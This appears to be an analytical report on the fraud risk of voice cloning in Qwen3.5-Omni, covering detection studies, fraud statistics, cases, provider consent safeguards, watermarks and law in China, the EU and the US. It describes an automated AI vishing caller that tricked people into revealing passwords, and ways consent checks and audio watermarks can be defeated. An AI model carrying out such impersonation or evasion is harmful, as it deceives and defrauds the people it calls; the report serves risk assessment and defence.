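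In the largest test of conversational voices, listeners could usually tell that the AI systems were not human. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems for 20 to 60 seconds at a time. Another 397 people listened to these dialogues and to conversations between humans, and judged whether the second speaker was human. They judged the AI systems to be human in 7% to 31% of cases, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese.

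The systems answered sensibly, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely used fillers such as "um" or made breathing sounds. Li and colleagues also had speech synthesisers read out scripted dialogues. Judges took these for human more often than they did most of the conversational systems, so the way the systems conversed live seems to have revealed them as machines more than their voices did.

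This is still indirect evidence about Qwen3.5-Omni. Li and colleagues finished collecting judgements in September 2025, six months before the model's release, and the systems they tested used their own voices, not cloned voices of people the judges knew. The judges were also looking for a machine, which a victim usually isn't. On the other hand, the researchers evened out the pauses between speakers. In a real call, a delay of more than a second before every answer might make the victim suspicious, though the victim might also blame the connection.

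People can also give information to an AI caller whose voice they don't recognize. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested an AI system called ViKing, which phoned 240 people playing a company secretary. Of these, 124 (52%) revealed information that they should have protected, such as a password. The number fell from 46 of 60 in the first round to 20 of 60 in the fourth. The researchers made up the secrets, so the participants had nothing of their own to lose. The rates also cover only the AI caller, so they don't show whether a human or a recording would have done better.

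Other evidence is anecdotal. The ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) reports that a Brisbane radio host took several minutes to realise that a caller named "Daniel" was an AI. On the American radio programme Radiolab (2024), the journalist Evan Ratliff described sending an AI copy of himself to a therapy session by phone. The copy responded to a recorded instruction to press one by asking where they should begin.

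Fraudsters can also hold a live conversation in a cloned voice without conversational AI. TechNewsWorld's *Researchers Mount Vishing Attacks With Real-Time Voice Cloning* describes tests in which staff at the security company NCC Group called real organisations using live voice conversion and obtained confidential information. A human caller can improvise and respond with natural timing, and Qwen3.5-Omni lacks both abilities to some extent.

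The model's other voice features may help an impersonator less than one would expect from their names. With the default acoustic detection, the model may stop speaking whenever the listener murmurs "uh-huh". It may also lose a requested emotion after a few answers, as other models did in Lin and colleagues' tests, so a supposedly terrified caller could soon sound calm and be less convincing than ten seconds of recorded crying.

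None of these studies tests whether the same cloned voice is more deceptive in live conversation than in a recording. In *Digital Lyrebirds*, people trusted a voice chatbot more in an investment game when it spoke in a clone of their own voice. This shows that cloning can affect trust in a machine, but the participants weren't mistaking the chatbot for another person. Conversation could plausibly make a clone more deceptive, but nobody has shown this for Qwen3.5-Omni.

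### What the fraud figures count

The most detailed official figures come from the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the FBI's office for reports of online crime. For 2025, it counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. The marketing news site PPC Land gives these totals:

| 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|
| All complaints to IC3 | 1,008,597 | $20.9 billion |
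| Complaints that mention AI | 22,364 | $893 million |

Complaints that mention AI therefore account for 2.2% of the total and 4.3% of the losses. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million.

These figures cover more than cloned voices. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* explains that scammers also used fake social media profiles, identity documents and videos. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses. Distress scams, in which someone pretends to be a relative in trouble, are the closest category to the calls that parents fear. PPC Land puts AI-related losses from these at just over $5 million, or less than 1% of the $893 million.

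The true figure could be higher or lower. The FBI said that it may be undercounting the use of AI, and a victim who never suspects a clone won't report one. But a victim may also blame AI for a call from a human impostor. In Barrington and colleagues' experiment, listeners mistook a third of real voices for artificial ones, so a victim's impression is weak evidence of whether a scammer used AI.

Much fraud also works without a cloned voice. A summary from IC3 lists losses of $3 billion from business email compromise, in which criminals use or imitate a company's email accounts, and $798 million from people posing as government officials. Some of the callers posing as officials may have used AI, but they wouldn't need to clone a particular voice if the victim had never met the official.

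All these figures are for 2025, so they can't show any effect of Qwen3.5-Omni. Even a sharp rise in 2026 wouldn't show which software was responsible.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

On 9 July 2025, Sharon Brightwell lost $15,000 after hearing what seemed to be her daughter crying on the phone. The caller said there had been an accident and she needed money for a lawyer. "There is nobody that could convince me that it wasn't her," Brightwell said, according to Live Science. Her certainty shows how persuasive the call was, but not how the scammers produced the voice. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reported a similar case in October 2026.

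In September 2026, Greek police said they had broken up a criminal group that used AI tools to clone the voices of victims' relatives. Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026) reports two arrests near Athens and estimated proceeds of more than €1 million. The total covers all the group's frauds and thefts, so cloned voices may have brought in only part of it. The claim that the group used AI comes from investigators, so it is stronger evidence than a victim's impression of a call.

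Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported in October that scammers had impersonated an American sheriff. Sheriffs give interviews and speak in public, so samples of their voices are easy to find. Whether the copy helped depends on whether the people who took the calls knew the sheriff's voice.

The published accounts don't link any of these cases to Qwen3.5-Omni, and Brightwell's happened more than eight months before the model's release. People may still have misused the model without anyone identifying it, because victims can't tell by listening which company's software produced a voice, and police may never find out.

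### What this model adds

To measure the model's effect, we would have to compare the model with what the fraudster would otherwise have used. Suppose an older service would have convinced 58 out of 100 people and Qwen3.5-Omni would convince 60. The new model would then be responsible for only two of the 60 deceptions.

Cheap voice cloning was already available two years before Qwen3.5-Omni. In January 2024, Democratic voters in New Hampshire, estimated to number in the tens of thousands, received a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the audio was paid $150 and used ElevenLabs, which offered cloning from $5 a month. Alibaba charges far less per voice, but saving a few dollars makes little difference to someone trying to steal $15,000.

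Alibaba's Qwen Team had also released a free alternative, Qwen3-TTS, under the Apache 2.0 licence in January 2026, two months before Qwen3.5-Omni. Anyone can run it on their own hardware, where Alibaba can't see what they do with it. It can start speaking in under a tenth of a second, and a developer can make it converse by using it as the last in a chain of separate models.

Qwen3.5-Omni saves a developer some work compared with such a chain. It also speaks 29 languages, while the Qwen team trained Qwen3-TTS on 10. The extra languages could help a fraudster who doesn't speak the victim's language, although MiniMax and ElevenLabs also sell cloning in many languages. The quality of the copy probably matters less, since Plus was only slightly ahead of MiniMax in speaker similarity.

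Automation could have a larger effect than any gain in realism. Unlike a human caller, software can hold many conversations at once, so even a method that rarely works could become profitable. But ViKing had already automated impersonation calls in 2024, so Qwen3.5-Omni at most made them easier to set up.

Qwen3.5-Omni also adds less to the risk of impersonation now that newer models exist. In *Qwen3.8-Omni* (2026), Alibaba reports that the successor clones voices better than rival systems from MiniMax and ByteDance, and it costs much less to run. If Alibaba withdrew Qwen3.5-Omni now, its customers could do the same things with the newer model.

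Qwen3.5-Omni is in one respect less useful for fraud than Qwen3-TTS, because a customer has to open an account and send the voice sample to Alibaba, which could refuse it or record who submitted it. Someone able to run Qwen3-TTS can avoid this, so any additional risk from Qwen3.5-Omni comes mostly from people who lack the skill to build a talking clone themselves.

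## Safeguards and law on cloned voices

Alibaba receives every voice sample before anyone can use the clone, so it could ask for proof that the speaker agreed. Its documentation for Qwen3.5-Omni doesn't mention asking for this. Alibaba Cloud's Chinese cloning guide makes the customer responsible for having the right to use the voice, while the Qwen Cloud guide for international customers has no notice about rights.

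### What Alibaba asks of its customers

The enrolment request has no field for the speaker's identity or consent. The service screens samples for forbidden words, but the guides don't describe any check on who is speaking or any list of blocked voices, such as those of politicians.

Alibaba sets stricter conditions elsewhere. Alibaba Cloud's terms for Model Studio, the platform that sells Qwen3.5-Omni, limit free trials of voice cloning to the customer's own voice. Its *Custom Voice* guide to cloning for automated phone calls requires the speaker's explicit consent and excludes celebrities' voices.

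| Service | Whose voice the customer may clone | Proof required in the documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Free trials in Model Studio | Only their own | None beyond the customer's promise |
| Qwen3.5-Omni through the API | Any voice they have the right to use | None |
| Automated phone calls | That of anyone who has explicitly agreed, except celebrities | None |

Even in the strictest case, the customer only has to name the voice, upload a file and click a few buttons. Alibaba may run checks that it doesn't disclose. It also requires identity authentication from companies on one of its team subscriptions, but this doesn't establish whose voice is in the sample.

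The trial terms forbid customers to remove "AI-generated" labels and commit Alibaba to deleting the original recording after cloning. The guides for paying customers contain neither provision. The only watermark option in Alibaba Cloud's current list of cloning settings is for MiniMax's models, which Alibaba also sells. This option is off by default and adds an audible rhythm to the end of a demonstration clip.

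Alibaba Cloud promises on its *Service Agreements* page not to train models on what customers send or receive through the API. On an undated product page, it also advertises automatic monitoring of generated content and encrypted archiving of logs. Such monitoring could detect a forbidden word more easily than an ordinary sales pitch in a voice cloned without consent.

A customer can delete a cloned voice at any time, but the command requires that customer's API key. Someone who discovers that a stranger has cloned their voice must therefore ask the stranger or Alibaba to delete it.

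The evaluation in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* covers understanding and speech generation but has no section on misuse of voice cloning, so the report does not show how often Alibaba would catch an unauthorised voice sample.

### How other providers handle consent

Voice cloning companies commonly rely on the customer's word that the speaker has consented. Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, examined six such companies in March 2025. For the products it tested, four of them (ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify) had no technical means of confirming consent and only required customers to tick a box or make a similar declaration. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, had added steps that made unauthorised cloning harder.

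MiniMax puts the responsibility on customers, much as Alibaba does. Its *最终用户许可协议（EULA）*, the user agreement for its developer platform, describes the company as a neutral provider of technical services.

OpenAI, Google and Microsoft require more in their developer services for custom voices. The speaker has to record a set statement agreeing to the use of their voice, and the customer submits that recording with the sample.

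### A spoken consent phrase

A speech recogniser can check that the speaker in a consent recording said the required words, and a speaker-verification model can compare the voice with the one in the sample to be cloned. These checks stop someone from cloning a voice using only an old interview with the speaker.

Requiring a spoken statement doesn't stop someone from cloning the voice with another tool and having the clone read the statement. Comparing the statement with the voice sample offers little protection, because MiniMax's test showed that a clone can match the sample more closely than a second real recording does. A threshold low enough to accept most real speakers would probably accept most good clones too.

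A provider could instead display a random sentence and give the speaker a few seconds to read it aloud. But a fast cloning model such as Qwen3-TTS could do this in time, so the provider would also need to detect synthetic speech.

A consent phrase still makes misuse harder, and someone who has faked one can hardly claim an honest mistake. Alibaba could easily add a check that the recording contains the phrase, because its service already compares recordings with the transcripts customers supply.

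### Watermarks and how they fail

An audio watermark is a pattern in the sound that people can't hear but a matching detector can find. It may carry a message, such as a number identifying the provider or the account. Ordinary changes to the audio, such as MP3 compression or added noise, often leave it intact.

Neural codecs are more destructive to watermarks than ordinary edits are. A neural codec uses one network to compress speech into codes and another to rebuild it, much as Qwen3.5-Omni's decoder turns speech tokens into sound. The codec is designed to preserve what listeners notice, and they don't notice a good watermark, so the rebuilt speech may lose it. *NeuMark* (2026) warns that a watermark that survives ordinary edits may not survive a neural codec.

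*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) tested three watermarks by passing speech through a codec called EnCodec four times. The detector still found 11.2% of the watermarks made by AudioSeal and none of those made by WavMark. It found 89.3% of those made by the paper's own method, DeltaMark, but the message fared much worse:

| Treatment of speech marked by DeltaMark | Watermark found | Message recovered |
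|---|---|---|
| Four passes through EnCodec at 24 kbps | 89.3% | 24.6% |
| Compression to 6 kbps | 92.5% | 37.0% |
| Compression to 3 kbps | 54.6% | 4.1% |

Finding the watermark shows that a clip is synthetic, which may be enough for a platform to label it. To learn which customer made the clip, an investigator needs the watermark's message, which was lost in most cases.

Other new designs do better than the older ones. *DuraMark* (2026) hides its pattern in the timing of speech while the model generates it. Its detector found more than 95% of the watermarks across the attacks tested, including neural codecs. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) trained a watermark to survive two codecs, Mimi and SNAC, but detection on even these stayed at or below 90%. The watermark held up well against EnCodec and DAC, which were not used in training, but less well against two other codecs.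 A watermark that works today may therefore fail against future codecs.

That paper set its detector to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips, so a platform that checked a million of them would wrongly flag about 10,000. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that a person spoke, because the speech may come from a model that never adds one.

### Detectors, call-backs and passwords

Detectors of synthetic speech work without the provider's cooperation. They are trained on examples of real and generated voices to find traces that generation leaves behind, such as unnatural detail in the high frequencies. A new model may leave different traces, which makes its speech harder to detect. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test published in 2025, collected fakes that had circulated online in 2024. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, open-source audio detectors scored 48% lower than on older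 tests, so some did little better than chance. Commercial detectors did better but fell short of human forensic analysts.

Even a good detector would have trouble screening phone calls, because most calls are genuine. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice, and the detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of real voices. In 100,000 calls it would catch 90 clones and flag 999 real voices, so only about 8% of its warnings would be correct.

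Call-backs and passwords don't depend on how the voice sounds, so better cloning doesn't weaken them. In a call-back, the person hangs up and dials a number they already had for the relative the caller claims to be. This defeats a faked caller ID, since the return call goes to the number's real owner. It fails if the relative doesn't answer, if a thief has taken over the relative's number, or if the victim believes the relative's phone is broken and dials a number the caller gives.

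A family can also agree on a password that never appears online. Cloning a voice from a sample doesn't provide the password, but a frightened parent may accept an excuse for not giving it, or reveal it by prompting the caller. Neither method helps viewers of a shopping stream, who have no private connection with the host.

### China

Article 1023 of China's Civil Code applies the rules on a person's likeness to their voice, so using someone's voice generally requires their consent.

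The Beijing Internet Court applied this to AI in April 2024. A voice actor had recorded audiobooks for a media company, which passed the recordings to a software company. The software company used them to build a text-to-speech voice, and the actor later found it in an app. The court held that the law protects a synthetic voice if the public, or people in the relevant field, can recognise the person from its timbre, intonation and style. Owning the copyright in the recordings had not given the media company the right to let others clone the voice. The court ordered the media company and the software company to pay 250,000 yuan. It ordered no damages from the companies that had only sold or used the finished product, because it found they weren't at fault.

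Under the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis of Internet Information Services*, in force since 10 January 2023, a company that offers tools for editing faces or voices must prompt its users to inform the person whose face or voice is edited and get their separate consent, meaning consent to that particular use. The company doesn't have to collect the consent itself. Alibaba's call service mentions explicit consent, but the notice in its Qwen3.5-Omni guide mentions only the customer's rights in the voice, and it's doubtful that this satisfies the duty to prompt users.

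Consent to clone a voice also involves privacy law. According to a presentation hosted by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, developers must tell a singer the purpose, method and scope before extracting a voiceprint for training.

Since 1 September 2025, China has also required two kinds of label on AI-generated content. The first must be visible or audible. For audio, it can be a spoken notice, a label on the screen or a short rhythm, which a national standard defines as the Morse code for "AI". The second is a record in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. A provider may omit the visible or audible label if the user asks, but it must first make the user responsible for labelling and then keep records for at least six months.

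The metadata rule is hard to apply to live speech. Qwen3.5-Omni's live service sends raw audio chunks, which have no metadata. For uploaded files, one of Alibaba's Java examples builds the audio file on the customer's computer, with a header that describes only the format. If developers copy this example, the file will lack the required record unless they add it themselves.

### The European Union

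The EU's AI Act requires openness about synthetic voices, with three duties that matter here:

- **Providers** must mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible.
- **Providers of systems that talk to people** must design them to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious.
- **Businesses that use the systems** must disclose deepfakes, including audio that falsely seems to be a real person speaking.

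These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect in July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Qwen3.5-Omni came out in March, so if Alibaba offers it in the EU, that later deadline has just passed. Fines for a large company can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of the three duties requires the speaker's consent. A speaker who wants to insist on consent has to rely on data protection law, since a recording of an identifiable person is personal data, and on national laws on personality rights, so the outcome can differ between member states.

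### The United States

Federal law regulates phone calls more than cloned voices. In February 2024, after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Callers generally need the recipient's prior consent to use them. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. In 2025, the Supreme Court held that district courts don't have to follow the commission's reading of this law, so they could rule differently on AI voices.

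US states provide most of the protection for the voice itself. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulations of anyone's voice, famous or not. It also allows claims against companies that supply a tool whose primary purpose is to make unauthorised copies, which probably excludes a general conversation model with a cloning feature. California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden marks in synthetic audio and offer a free detector. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026.

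A 2025 ruling showed how much legal protection against voice cloning can depend on state law. Two voice actors had sued Lovo, claiming that it had sold AI copies of their voices. A federal judge in New York dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims, but let their claims under New York's civil rights and consumer protection laws go ahead.

The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over digital replicas of a person's voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised ones after a complaint. Members of Congress reintroduced it in April 2025, and it was still a bill in early 2026. It will lapse if it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

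### A streamer's voice sells tea

Suppose a shop takes 15 seconds of audio from a streamer's broadcast, clones her voice with Qwen3.5-Omni and uses it for an AI host that sells tea, all without her consent.

In China, she first has to show that people can recognise her. Recognition by viewers of tea streams could be enough, even without national fame. If her former agency owns the broadcast and let the shop use it, the 2024 ruling suggests that this permission doesn't cover a clone of her voice. The same court has since found a company liable for selling books with an AI copy of a well-known person's voice. The shop must also label the host as AI, but a label wouldn't replace her consent.

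Her claim against Alibaba is weaker. In 2024 the court excused companies that weren't at fault, and Alibaba could argue that it didn't know whose voice the shop had uploaded. That changes once she sends a notice with evidence. Under the Civil Code, an online service that fails to act on such a notice can be liable for the further harm.

If the streamer lives in Germany and the shop sells there, the AI Act requires the shop to disclose the imitation, but it gives her no compensation for the use of her voice. She would have to sue for that under German law. In a similar case in August 2025, a Berlin court awarded €4,000 to a well-known dubbing actor. A YouTuber had used an AI imitation of his voice in two videos that also promoted an online shop. The court based the amount on what a licence would have cost. A little-known streamer might get less, so a lawsuit could hardly be worthwhile.

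In the United States, the robocall rule doesn't apply to a live stream, but it would apply if the shop phoned customers with the same voice. Tennessee's law would protect the streamer well if it applies to her case. In California, a 1988 decision protects voices that are distinctive and widely known, so a streamer with 5,000 followers may not qualify. The singer Bette Midler won that case after Ford imitated her voice in a commercial.

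In all three places, she needs to find out who made the clone. An inaudible watermark could help, but compressing the stream may damage the message the watermark carries. Alibaba's account records would be better evidence if she or the police could obtain them.

### What a hosted model makes possible

Each live session sends Alibaba the cloned voice's identifier, so the company could find the shop's account and disable the voice for new conversations. It could also add watermarks on its servers, where the shop can't switch them off, and improve its checks without customers having to update anything.

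A provider has none of these powers over a model that runs from downloaded weights. If the shop ran Qwen3-TTS on its own computer, Alibaba couldn't see the sample or withdraw the voice. Alibaba could publish the model with a watermarking program, but the shop could remove it. The streamer would have to act against the shop and the platform showing the stream.

Revoking a voice has limits too. The shop can still play audio it has saved, and it can easily upload the same sample again under a new name or account. To prevent re-uploads, Alibaba would have to compare every new sample with the voices it has blocked. It would need to store voiceprints of people who never signed up for its service, and a strict match could shut out someone who merely sounds like the streamer. Even if Alibaba blocked the shop, the shop could switch to a downloadable model.
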